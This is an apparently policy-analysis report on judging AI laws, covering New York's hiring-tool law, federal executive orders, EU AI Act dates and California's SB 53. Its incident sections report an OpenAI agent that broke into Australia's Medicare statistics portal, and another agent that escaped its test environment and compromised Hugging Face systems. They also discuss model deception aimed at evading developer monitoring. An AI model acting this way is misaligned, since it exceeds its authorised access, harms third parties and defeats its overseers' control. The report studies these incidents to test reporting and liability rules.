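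Even the Comptroller's figure doesn't measure how many employers comply. The 32 companies came from lists of companies with published bias audits, compiled by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union. Both reviews therefore looked only at employers that had made some effort to comply, and left out any that used a covered tool but posted nothing.

The Comptroller's staff also tested the complaint system by calling 311, the city's information line, with complaints about hiring tools. Three-quarters of the calls never reached DCWP, and one caller was told to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law. Most of the calls were not recorded as complaints about hiring tools.

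DCWP received only two real complaints in two years, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a vendor's guide. If only a quarter of callers get through, two complaints would mean about eight attempts, still very few in a city of more than eight million people. Lost calls are therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the low count. More probably, most candidates never learn that software ranked them, and those who do can't tell whether the law covers it.

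In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), DCWP's head at the time told the City Council that the agency had no expertise in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to fill that gap when the law passed. She also said that it hadn't received a significant number of complaints and would continue with an "education-first approach". In its response to the Comptroller, DCWP said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. But its complaint line was broken and its review missed most problems, so it wouldn't have seen much evidence either way.

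DCWP agreed to adopt ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to research why complaints were so rare, to create a process for finding violations without complaints, or to investigate fully the potential violations that the Comptroller had found. It agreed to check whether employers renew their audits each year.

Sources disagree on whether DCWP could have looked for violations proactively. Wright and colleagues write that the law gives the agency no proactive powers to investigate, while Timko and Schmidt report the Comptroller's view that the law allows proactive enforcement. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) notes that the agency's commissioner has subpoena authority, though its account mainly concerns the city's consumer-protection law. The disagreement matters mainly for finding employers that have posted nothing, since anyone can read the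 posted audits.

#### What changed in 2026

Local Law 144's duties stayed the same in 2026, but the agency that enforces it got a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who came from the FTC with a reputation for aggressive enforcement. In *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine* (2026), he reported 409 staff in May and an authorised headcount of 561, the highest in the agency's history. He listed more than a dozen recent enforcement actions on issues such as delivery workers' pay, junk fees and used-car sales, none of them under Local Law 144.

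The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that Levine's AI strategy, set out in the autumn, emphasises enforcing existing laws. WilmerHale expects algorithmic decisions to be one of the agency's priorities and advises companies to make an inventory of their hiring tools. An assessor can't yet count these signs of intent as enforcement. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) won't add any, since it only orders a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees.

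A modest random check would give better evidence of compliance. Suppose DCWP chose 60 employers at random, required each to say which hiring software it uses and how, and found none using a covered tool without an audit. It could then be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the city's employers were violating the audit requirement. (When a sample contains no violations, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the sample size.) DCWP would need a larger sample to estimate the compliance rate among employers that use covered tools, because many of the 60 wouldn't use one.

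### Executive orders as lists of tasks

Executive orders usually name the agency that has to act, so they don't have New York's problem of not knowing who has the duty. An assessor can split an order into tasks and record for each the owner, the deadline and the public document that would prove completion. The 2023 executive order on AI is a good example because one section dealt with synthetic content, including cloned voices.

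| Task | Owner | Deadline | Public proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report on ways to authenticate, label and detect synthetic content | Commerce Department | 26 June 2024 | The report |
| Write guidance on the methods for authentication and detection | Commerce Department, with the White House budget office | 180 days after the report | The guidance |
| Tell agencies how to label and authenticate the content they publish | White House budget office | 180 days after the guidance | A memorandum to agencies |

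Even the first row takes some judgement. The order required the Commerce Department to submit its report to White House officials by June 2024, but not to publish it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which is part of the department, published a draft in April and the final version in November. Publication five months after the deadline doesn't prove that anyone missed it. A tracker needs a written rule for such cases, including whether a draft counts.

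The memorandum in the third task would have been due in mid-2025 if each step had taken the full time allowed, but *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* notes that the order was rescinded in January of that year. Because the budget office's task ended before that deadline, "lapsed" is a better label than "not done", and the label should include the date of the rescission.

Lawrence, Cui and Ho at Stanford used this task-by-task method in *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy* (2022). They divided two earlier executive orders on AI and the AI in Government Act into 45 requirements and searched for public evidence that each had been implemented. They could verify fewer than 40% as implemented. Nearly half of the agencies they checked, including some that clearly used machine learning, had not published the required inventory of their AI uses.

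The figure measures what the public could confirm. Some agencies may have done the work without publishing it, so the true rate of implementation could have been higher. But an inventory meant to inform the public can't do so until it is published, so publication is the right test for that duty, at least.

Stanford researchers later tracked the 2023 order, dividing it into 150 requirements. Such trackers were useful while the order was in force, and they are still a good record of what agencies had done by particular dates. But a requirement marked "completed" then may no longer provide a safeguard.

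The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, can see records that outside researchers can't. It reported in December 2023 that 20 of the 23 agencies it reviewed had listed about 1,200 current and planned uses of AI. Fifteen of those 20 inventories were incomplete or inaccurate. A tracker that recorded only whether each agency had an inventory would have marked all 20 as done.

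New York City has a similar weakness in how it oversees its own AI. The Comptroller's office followed up in 2026 on recommendations it made in 2023 and found that the city still had no complete inventory of the AI tools its agencies use, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). Follow-up reviews like this are rare, and they are helpful because they check whether an agency did what it promised after the first review.

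GAO's results for the 2023 order were much better. In September 2024 it reported that agencies had fully implemented all 13 of the management and staffing requirements it had selected for review, including setting up councils and planning how to recruit people with AI skills. This result isn't comparable with the Stanford team's 40%, because the tasks differ in difficulty and GAO had better access.

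A perfect score on such tasks also doesn't mean that any risk has fallen. If agencies had completed all three synthetic-content tasks in the table, official government videos might now carry reliable labels, but scammers who clone voices would face no new obstacle. Most tasks in an executive order produce a report, a plan or a committee, and someone else usually has to act on the result before the public benefits.

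Adding a column for the step that follows each task therefore helps. Beside "report on detection methods", for example, an assessor might write "telephone companies adopt one of them". If the order doesn't assign that step to anyone, the assessor can record this and still mark the task as complete.

The number of requirements also keeps changing. In September 2025 GAO counted 94 government-wide AI requirements in laws, orders and guidance. An assessor reporting the share that agencies had completed would need to use the list as it stood on a set date, because a new president can raise the percentage by cancelling unfinished requirements.

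### The EU AI Act in December 2026

The EU AI Act needs a different approach because its duties start at different times. The May 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, moved several dates. Some duties also took effect before the power to fine for breaching them.

| Duty | Applies from | Fines possible from |
|---|---|---|
| Original bans, such as on social scoring and some manipulative AI | 2 February 2025 | 2 August 2025 |
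| Duties on providers of general-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2026 |
| Transparency, such as marking synthetic content | 2 August 2026, with some grace periods | When the duty applies |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of children, or intimate images of people without their consent | 2 December 2026 | When the duty applies |
| High-risk systems used alone, such as for hiring or credit scoring | 2 December 2027 | When the duty applies |
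| High-risk systems built into regulated products | 2 August 2028 | When the duty applies |

The duties in the first four rows apply in December 2026, though the newest ban is only days old. The Omnibus postponed the last two rows, which contain most of the Act's detailed requirements. It also gave member states until August 2027 to set up regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test AI under supervision, and changed the grace periods for transparency and watermarking. An assessor therefore has to look up the date for each duty and kind of system.

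The number of fines in 2026 would be a poor measure of whether model providers comply. The European Commission had no power to fine them during the first year of their duties, and by December it had held that power for only four months. An investigation of a large company can easily take longer. Providers also have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market in August 2025, so one of those models may be lawful without the required documents until then.

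The bans are a better subject for a first test because authorities, where they exist, have been able to punish breaches of the original bans since August 2025. Each member state had to name its national authorities by that month, but many missed the deadline.

An assessor counting the states that have named an authority should include only appointments with legal effect, because a bill or press release that proposes a regulator gives it no powers. The assessor should also check whether the authority has people who can do the work, since a government can add AI to the duties of its telecoms regulator without hiring anyone. Most countries rely on older bodies. Schwab and colleagues found that four in five of the governance bodies they mapped had mandates that predate general-purpose AI. The Act requires member states to report to the Commission every two years on their authorities' money and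 staff, and on whether these are adequate. Those reports are worth reading closely, though each government is assessing its own authorities.

Missing standards are the other obstacle. The Act's requirements for high-risk systems are broad, and technical standards are supposed to supply the detail. The Commission asked the European standards bodies to cover ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. The standards bodies missed the original deadline of April 2025, and the Commission gave the delay as one of its reasons for postponing the high-risk duties.

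A company can comply without a standard, but neither the company nor an inspector can be sure that the other will agree with its reading of, for example, "appropriate" accuracy. Illinois has a similar gap in its hiring rules. Cunningham and Witt report that employers there have had to notify employees about certain uses of AI since January 2026, but that the state postponed the rules on how and when to do it. In both places an assessor should record that the supporting standard or rule is missing, because low compliance might then have little to do with unwillingness.

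The EU's postponement of the high-risk duties is defensible. If the duties had started on time, without standards or inspectors, companies might have spent heavily on paperwork that later turned out to be wrong, and the authorities would not have enforced the law at first. But people who apply for jobs or loans in the EU have to wait until December 2027 for these protections.

### Indicators, and how each can mislead

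Five figures are worth collecting for almost any law. None of them is safe to use alone.

| Indicator | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Whether anyone is available to enforce the law | DCWP's 561 authorised posts included 152 that were not yet active, and its staff enforce many other laws |
| Inspections | Whether the regulator looks for breaches | DCWP looked at 32 companies and missed most of the potential violations |
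| Reports received | Whether victims and companies use the official channel | Numbers fall when calls get lost and rise after publicity |
| Sanctions | Whether a breach has consequences | A count of zero may cover a period when nobody could impose a fine |
| Share of duty-bearers complying | Whether people do what the law requires | Nobody may know how many duty-bearers there are |

The last of these is the most informative and usually the hardest to get. It also depends on how strictly the assessor defines compliance. In the Cornell study, the count of compliant employers falls from 18 to 11 if compliance means posting both an audit and a notice that met the researchers' reading of the law. Some of the missing notices may have gone to candidates by email, which the law allows.

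Anyone counting inspections should also check whether the inspecting body can act on its findings. In the 20 jurisdictions Schwab and colleagues studied, almost every body that evaluates AI models lacks that power. Its evaluations may produce valuable knowledge, but they shouldn't count as enforcement.

Low enforcement is the hardest pattern to interpret because several different causes can produce it. Companies may be complying. People may not know about the law, or may not know that a machine made the decision they could complain about. The regulator may also be neglecting its job. An assessor has to look for evidence that would distinguish between these explanations.

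If companies are complying, an independent re-check of a random sample should find few breaches. Researchers can detect ignorance of the law by asking employers and applicants what it requires. To detect neglect, the assessor can send test complaints, as the Comptroller did, and see what happens to them. More than one of these explanations can be true. In New York, the evidence for neglect up to June 2025 is strong, ignorance among applicants is likely, and it is unknown whether employers that posted nothing were complying.

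An increase in enforcement is also hard to interpret. If DCWP fills its new posts and brings 20 cases over hiring tools in 2027, violations may have increased, or the agency may just have started finding violations it used to miss. An assessor could distinguish the two by having the same reviewers apply the same checklist to a new random sample each year, whatever the agency's caseload. The assessor would have to take the first sample before the new inspectors start work.

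## Testing the law on scenarios and real incidents

In a scenario test, researchers take one concrete case, real or invented, and work out which legal duties applied at each point. This shows how several laws, companies and agencies would deal with a single harm, and it can reveal gaps between laws that each look sound on their own. A random sample can't show this, though it can measure how many people comply with one law.

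The test has six steps:

1. Fix the facts, with a source for each one.
2. Put them on a timeline that shows when each thing happened and when each person or body learned of it.
3. List everyone who could have prevented, noticed or repaired the harm.
4. For each of them, at each point, ask which duty applied under the law in force on that date.
5. Ask who could have acted on a breach, and with what evidence.
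6. Mark the first point at which the law would have bitten, meaning that someone was breaking a binding duty and an authority or a victim could do something about it.

The assessor records the facts before reading the statute because someone who has just read it tends to fill in missing details so that it fits. The timeline has to include what people knew at each point because a duty to report usually starts when someone discovers the harm. If nobody discovers it for two months, a 72-hour deadline that runs from discovery doesn't start until then.

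### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an AI agent that OpenAI was running internally broke into a website that provides statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Emails and text messages later tabled in parliament give dates for most of what followed. This timeline comes mainly from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), and its last date comes from the same publication's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026).

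| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew by then |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent, asked to research medical spending, fails to get non-public data from a health-statistics institute and then breaks into the Medicare portal | Apparently nobody |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date, after reviewing past agent runs | OpenAI |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox for security tip-offs from the public at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | OpenAI |
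| 11 September | Security staff find the email during a daily check | Staff at Services Australia |
| About 19 September | The news reaches the prime minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator | Senior government |
| 24 September | The prime minister announces the breach | The public |

OpenAI reported by email that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file on the server. The company found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

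The organisations that could have acted were OpenAI, Services Australia, the police and the government's cyber agencies. The agent is excluded because software can't have legal duties.

Australia relies mostly on existing law for AI, so the fourth step involves reviewing general statutes. The law firm Sparke Helmore identifies the main criminal and privacy provisions that could apply to break-ins by AI agents, and other statutes add some reporting duties.

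| Rule | Who has the duty | Did it apply here? |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal Code, section 478.1: no unauthorised access to restricted data | Everyone | Possibly, but intent is hard to prove |
| Criminal Code, section 477.2: no unauthorised modification of data | Everyone | Doubtful: the test file may count as a modification, but the offence also requires recklessness about impairing the data or the computer |
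| Privacy Act: protect personal information, and assess and report serious breaches | The body that holds the information | Probably not, since the agent apparently reached no personal information |
| Privacy Act: liability for serious invasions of privacy | Anyone who invades someone's privacy | No known victim |
| Critical-infrastructure law: report serious incidents within 12 or 72 hours | The operator of the affected asset | Probably not, for a statistics website |
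| Cyber Security Act: report a ransomware payment within 72 hours | The business that pays | No, since nobody paid a ransom |

The Cyber Security Act also limits what the government may do with information that organisations give the National Cyber Security Coordinator about an incident, but this reporting is voluntary, according to HSF Kramer (2024), another law firm.

All of the reporting duties in the table fall on the victim of an attack or the holder of the data, and none fall on the company whose software carried out the attack. From 12 August to 10 September, OpenAI knew about the breach and Services Australia apparently didn't, so in this case the law gave the reporting duties to the wrong party. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, from the prime minister's department (PM&C), found the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure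 inadequate. It recommended that the government "consider" mandatory AI safety reporting, which fits the conclusion that no such duty existed.

The criminal offence came closest to applying. Section 478.1 requires that a person intended the access and knew it was unauthorised. Blaine Hattie, a lawyer whom Information Age interviewed, called AI agents "a poor fit" for such offences because an agent can't legally intend anything. A prosecutor would have to show the intent of the company or someone in it, though the Criminal Code allows a court to infer a company's intent from a culture that tolerated the offence. The defence could also dispute whether the data was "restricted", because the offence covers only data behind an access control and OpenAI wrote that the agent got in through the public interface without an account or password.

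OpenAI will not face criminal penalties over the breach, according to a Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). That doesn't settle whether OpenAI broke the law. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister didn't answer directly when a reporter asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had broken no law. The cautious entry for this case is therefore that an offence may have applied on 19 June, but nobody has shown it could be enforced. The law had no effect on the delay in telling the government.

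### Running the case again

Changing one fact at a time shows what the result depends on. If the agent had copied patients' records, Services Australia would have had to assess the breach within 30 days of suspecting it (Johnson Winter Slattery, 2024) and probably notify the patients. More law would have applied because the harm was more serious, but the warning would have come no sooner, since the 30 days would have started only after OpenAI's email, 83 days after the break-in. If an OpenAI employee had told the agent to break in, intent would have been much easier to prove, making a prosecution realistic.

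An assessor can also apply a different law to the same facts. In November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations and announced plans for an AI safety regulator, with legislation to follow in 2027. The prime minister again did not directly answer when asked whether the new laws would have caught the June breach. The details of those laws don't exist yet, but an assessor can partly answer the question from the timeline.

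If the new law required developers to report an incident within 72 hours of discovering it, OpenAI's report would have been due by 15 August, 26 days before its email. The deadline would not shorten the 54 days between the break-in and OpenAI's discovery. That would require a duty to monitor agents as they run. One of the obligations under consideration, security controls at every stage of development, could include such a duty.

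The report would also need to go to someone who would read it and pass it on quickly, because a deadline for OpenAI would not have shortened the delay after its email arrived. The email sat unread in the tip-off inbox for almost 36 hours, and the news took about nine days to reach the coordinator. PM&C found that the government had designed its incident procedures for malicious attacks and that they didn't suit a new kind of incident like this one.

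Another recommendation is to consider a new offence for developers who do too little to stop their models from engaging in "harmful conduct". This would avoid the problem of intent. A prosecutor could argue that the developer did too little here because the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, also told Information Age that disconnecting the computer from the internet could have prevented the hack. But a court would still have to decide whether reading some program files is "harmful conduct", and the prime minister calls the direct implications minor.

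### The Hugging Face incident under EU law

The EU already has a reporting duty for AI developers. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI reported that an agent had broken out of its test environment, gained internet access and compromised systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to Sparke Helmore's summary, the agent also found ways to reach secret information, and no human intervened.

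Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable models. These providers must document serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". Applying this requirement to the Hugging Face case raises three difficulties.

One question is whether the Act covered the model at all. It excludes research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market. This exclusion wouldn't help OpenAI if the escaped model was already on sale in the EU, but if the model was unreleased, OpenAI could reasonably argue that the duty hadn't started. The exclusion doesn't extend to testing "in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials, so it doesn't fit an accidental escape well.

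The assessor then has to decide whether this was a "serious incident". The Act's definition covers an incident or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

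Stolen secrets don't clearly fit any of them. They might fit the third if they included personal data, or the fourth if a court counted damage to a company's systems as harm to property. The Hugging Face incident probably counts as a serious cybersecurity breach under the broader reading in the Commission's guidelines, which the Institute for Law & AI analyses. But a developer contesting a fine could argue that the Act's narrower text applies.

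The last difficulty is that the incident came to light less than two weeks before the Commission gained the power to fine model providers. The duty to report was already binding, but the Commission could not yet fine a provider for breaching it. OpenAI has signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, which allows five days for a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach, so there was a deadline to judge its conduct against. A public announcement doesn't satisfy Article 55, because the report has to go to the AI Office. The Act also protects the confidentiality of what companies tell the authorities, so an outsider may never learn whether or when OpenAI filed a report.

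The EU result is better than the Australian one because EU law puts a reporting duty on the right company and gives an office the job of receiving the report. But that result depends on a fact about the model's release and on a non-binding reading of "serious". Even if the same duty had covered the Medicare breach, it would have done little for Australia, because OpenAI would have reported to the EU office and the Australian government would have heard only if someone told it.

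### The Australian AI Legislation Stress Test

In August 2025, ten months before the Medicare breach, the Australian charity Good Ancestors published its AI Legislation Stress Test, a survey of 64 experts on five threats that included a very similar case. One threat was "unauthorised agent actions", in which an agent competently pursues a goal that nobody intended. The charity's example was an agent that is asked to do market research and breaks into confidential databases to get it.

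In Good Ancestors' *Horizon 2* (2025), a submission to the government, experts rated whether current government measures were adequate for each threat, how likely the threat was to cause at least moderate harm in Australia within five years, and how severe that harm would be. "Moderate" harm started at about nine deaths or A$20 million in costs, "significant" at 41 deaths or A$200 million, and "catastrophic" at more than 1,000 deaths or A$20 billion.

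| Threat | Rated current measures inadequate | Gave moderate or worse harm at least a 55% chance | Expected significant or worse harm if it occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable agent actions | 78% | 71% | 48% |
| Unauthorised agent actions | 80% | 47% | 43% |
| Misuse of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify | 86% | 52% | 67% |
| Access to dangerous capabilities, such as help with weapons | 84% | 33% | 77% |
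| Loss of control over an AI system | over 93% | 18% | 74% |

The experts thought loss of control was the least likely threat, but they were most dissatisfied with the measures against it. These views are compatible because 54% of the experts expected a loss of control to be catastrophic if it happened.

There are good reasons not to treat these large percentages as a finding about the law. Australians for AI Safety's press release, *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025), describes the respondents as experts from top universities, law firms and AI labs, a description that leaves out who chose them and how many declined. People who already worry about AI risk are more likely to answer a survey about it. Alexander Saeri, who contributed to the report, also led the Delphi survey behind Hung and colleagues' vulnerability ratings, so the two surveys aren't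 fully independent.

The organiser also had a position before it ran the survey. Good Ancestors Policy (2023) described itself as dedicated to reducing existential risk. It helps to organise Australians for AI Safety, whose scorecard for the 2025 election rated parties on whether they supported an Australian AI Act and an AI safety institute. The stress test then concluded in favour of an AI Act. The sampling and the choice of threats therefore need more explanation than they would from a neutral body. The organiser's position doesn't make the answers false, and a charity that cares about a subject is often the only body willing to pay for a survey of it.

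The choice of threats probably matters more than the choice of experts. Greg Sadler, the lead author, accepts that existing regulators are the right bodies to deal with AI in medical devices and aviation. *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025), an article in The Strategist on the findings, states that regulators have most AI risks under control. The five threats cut across the regulators' areas, so one would expect high ratings of inadequacy for them. These ratings can't show how well Australian law covers AI risks in general.

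The survey also asked for one judgement about "measures" as a whole. A respondent who thought the criminal law didn't reach AI agents and one who thought the police lacked staff would both have answered "inadequate", although these problems need different remedies. Respondents didn't have to cite a section of a statute. All 64 could be wrong on a point of law that one lawyer who knows section 478.1 could correct, and the percentages wouldn't show the error.

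A smaller problem is that Good Ancestors' key to the severity scale lists deaths and costs without a time period, while the press release gives the same ratings in deaths per year. Two respondents with the same expectations may have chosen different ratings because one pictured a single attack and the other a yearly toll.

Still, the charity's scenario was a good one. An agent did break into a government website while researching something ordinary, and the *Horizon 2* submission had warned that cybercrime offences might be hard to apply when an agent acts and no person has the required intent. Hattie made much the same point after the breach. The severity ratings remain untested, because one minor incident provides almost no evidence about the chance of an A$20 million one.

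The real case also differed from the scenario, in which a user gives an agent a task. The Medicare agent belonged to its developer and was running in internal training and evaluation, according to OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). According to the press release, the stress test found that an AI Act would be the best way to make developers assess their models before release. A law that required only pre-release assessment would have missed the Medicare breach, because the agent did its damage without being released. An expert survey is unlikely to reveal this kind of detail, which is clear almost at once from a timeline.

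### Simulated effects

Researchers can also skip the legal analysis and ask people to imagine the law in operation. In *Simulating Policy Impacts* (2024), Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos had GPT-4, then a leading language model, write short stories about harms from generative AI in the media, along with versions in which Article 50 of the EU AI Act was in force. Among other things, Article 50 requires companies to mark AI-generated content and people who publish deepfakes to disclose them. The researchers then had 234 people rate the stories for severity, plausibility, the scale of the harm and its effect on vulnerable groups.

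Readers thought that the transparency rule helped with harms to work and well-being, but that it did little for social cohesion or security.

The ratings measure how people perceived the stories. GPT-4 wrote the second version of each story, including the law's effects. If a newsroom in the story labels every synthetic image and readers trust the labels, the harm shrinks, even if real newsrooms would not comply or real readers would not notice the labels. A newer model would write a more convincing story, which could make the ratings more misleading.

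The method is more useful for finding weak claims. If readers see little improvement even in a story where everyone obeys the law, there is reason to doubt the claim that the law would fix the problem. Adding a third version, in which the law exists but half of the companies ignore it, would show how far the perceived benefit depends on compliance. Article 50 began to apply in August 2026, so researchers can now start to compare such predictions with what companies do, although grace periods will delay some of the evidence.

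### Choosing the cases

Testing a law on one case shows what the law does in that case. Assessors usually want to draw broader conclusions, and whether those hold depends heavily on how they found their cases.

Public incident databases, the obvious source of real cases, rely heavily on news reports. Suppose a country has 100 voice-cloning scams and 100 break-ins by AI agents in a year, and newspapers report 60 of the scams and 10 of the break-ins. A law that covers every scam but none of the break-ins covers half of the incidents. An assessor who tested it on the 70 reported cases would put its coverage at 86%.

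For almost three months no journalist could have reported the Medicare breach, and OpenAI itself found it only because the Hugging Face incident prompted a search through past activity. According to Information Age, OpenAI has since notified "dozens of third parties" about its models' behaviour. Most of those cases are not well known. Breaches at companies that never searched their records would not appear anywhere.

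Incidents also show only the cases where prevention failed. If a law prevented 95 out of 100 break-ins, the database would contain only the other five, and a test on those alone would make the law look useless. Studying near misses helps correct for this. On the morning of the Medicare breach, the same agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. A timeline of that attempt could show what stopped the agent and whether any law required it. The Australian review recommends looking at ways to encourage companies to report near misses, which would give assessors more such cases.

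Invented scenarios don't depend on press coverage, but their author can make almost any law fail. New York's main penalties for frontier developers apply above $500 million in yearly revenue, so a critic can always show a gap by writing about a developer with $499 million. A defender of the law can just as easily write about one with $20 billion. Testing one case on each side of the threshold is fairer, and it is then useful to find out how many real developers fall just below it.

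It helps to have someone who hasn't read the statute write the scenarios from the risk list and the law's claims. Some should be ordinary cases that the law ought to handle easily. A critic and a supporter of the law can each add a few, as long as the report shows who wrote which. The assessor should finalize the set before testing any scenario and publish every result, including those where the law worked.

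## An adequacy audit from start to finish

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is short enough to audit in a few pages, and a serious incident tested it in its first year. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047. It took effect in January 2026. The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy that an auditor would check against the state's official text.

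### Aims, definitions and duties

In the Act's findings, the Legislature said it wanted to "alert policymakers and the public to serious risks and harms" from the most advanced systems, and to keep authorities informed of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety". It also said the Act "aims to address" catastrophic risk. In the last finding, it stated a more modest intent, to create "more transparency", and added that safety will depend partly on developers taking due care.

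Most of these are promises about what officials and the public will know. The Act could fulfill them even if a model later helped someone build a weapon, so the audit should first judge whether the Act gives them that information, and assess separately whether it reduces harm.

The approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by a working group that Newsom convened after his veto. The report called the approach "trust but verify". Developers choose their own safety practices and disclose them, and the government checks. A California State Assembly committee analysis described the bill as taking a "very light-touch approach".

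Three definitions decide how far the Act reaches. The first two use the same thresholds as the New York and Illinois laws:

- A *frontier model* is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning.
- A *large frontier developer* is a company that has trained such a model, or started to, and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting its affiliates.
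- A *catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do this by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control.

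| Duty | Who has it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large frontier developers | Write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers | Publish basic facts about each new model; large developers add summaries of their risk assessments |
| Internal-use summaries | Large frontier developers | Send the state a summary of risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses |
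| Incident reports | All frontier developers | Report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Whistleblower protection | All frontier developers | Don't silence or punish safety staff who report dangers; large developers also need an anonymous internal channel |

### Three risks on six levels

The Act's definition of catastrophic risk includes the first two risks in this audit: weapons uplift (expert help with a weapon of mass destruction) and loss of control. The third, cloned-voice fraud against families, shows how an audit treats a risk the Legislature did not intend to cover.

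The ratings apply to duties to manage or report each risk. The confidence rating in brackets is the estimated likelihood that a second competent auditor would reach the same verdict from the same evidence.

| Level | Weapons uplift | Loss of control | Cloned-voice fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Named | Yes (high) | Yes (high) | Outside aims (medium) |
| 2. Described | Yes (high) | Yes (high) | Outside aims (high) |
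| 3. Binding | Yes (high) | Partly (medium) | Outside aims (high) |
| 4. Enforceable | Partly (medium) | Partly (low) | Outside aims (high) |
| 5. Carried out | Not known (medium) | Not known (medium) | Outside aims (high) |
| 6. Reduces harm | Not known (high) | Not known (high) | Outside aims (high) |

There is no total because a total would require assigning arbitrary numbers to "not known" and "outside aims".

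The "yes" for weapons uplift at the third level covers less than it might seem. As in New York, a large developer writes the framework it has to follow, and the Act doesn't forbid the release of a model that could help someone make a weapon.

At the fourth level, the attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation, but someone has to discover the violation first. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, argues that the Act has no systematic way to verify compliance and will depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues, is more favourable, describing the approach as one that empowers government bodies to check companies' claims. The Act's text mostly supports ARI's view. The Office of Emergency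 Services must review the incident reports it receives, but the Institute for Law & AI finds nothing in the Act that lets the office demand a technical investigation or even a follow-up report. The state's general investigative powers fill part of this gap, so the rating is "partly".

The legislators knew about the verification problem. CSIS recounts that they added a duty to hire third-party evaluators in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. Removing it deliberately doesn't excuse the Act in the way that "outside aims" does. The Act can't fail at preventing family scams, because the Legislature chose to leave them out of its goals. But the Legislature kept the goal of informing the authorities and gave up one means of achieving it, so it counts against the Act if officials miss a danger because nobody audits the developers.

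Cloned-voice fraud gets only medium confidence at the first level because the definition of catastrophic risk includes "theft by false pretense". A coder looking for fraud might find those words and mark the risk as named. But the definition covers such theft only when a model acts without meaningful human oversight and a single incident causes damage on a catastrophic scale. A scam that clones a daughter's voice to steal $5,000 meets neither condition. An audit of California law as a whole would still have to check whether other statutes cover this fraud.

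### Near misses and clusters

Loss of control scores lower than weapons uplift because of how the Act defines a critical safety incident. There are four kinds:

1. theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights that results in death or injury
2. harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
3. loss of control that causes death or injury
4. deception by a model to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk"

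The first three require somebody to suffer harm before a report is due.

Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, compared these rules with the EU AI Act. They reviewed both laws, the EU's code of practice and incident regimes in fields such as aviation and nuclear safety. From these they derived eight criteria for deciding when an incident needs an international response, then tried the criteria on ten documented AI incidents and variations of them.

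They found that neither law has a separate duty to report near misses. Under the EU code, information about near misses is included in reports on serious incidents, so it may arrive only every four weeks, or up to 60 days after the incident ends. Both laws also treat each incident separately, with no rule for adding up small incidents that share a cause. A small incident also can't qualify on the grounds that it threatens irreversible harm. EU law mentions irreversibility only for critical infrastructure, and California's incident rules don't mention it.

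Their point about near misses is slightly too strong for California. As *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) observes, the deception clause can make an event reportable before any harm occurs. But an event wouldn't qualify if a model escaped its controls without deceiving or hurting anyone.

To see the problem with clusters, suppose an agent uses the same software flaw to break into 200 companies in a month and causes $6 million in damage at each. The total is $1.2 billion, but no single break-in comes close to $1 billion. If nobody is injured and the agent doesn't deceive its developer, the developer may not have to report any of the break-ins. A lawyer could argue that the shared flaw makes this a single incident, and the Act doesn't define "incident" clearly enough to settle the argument.

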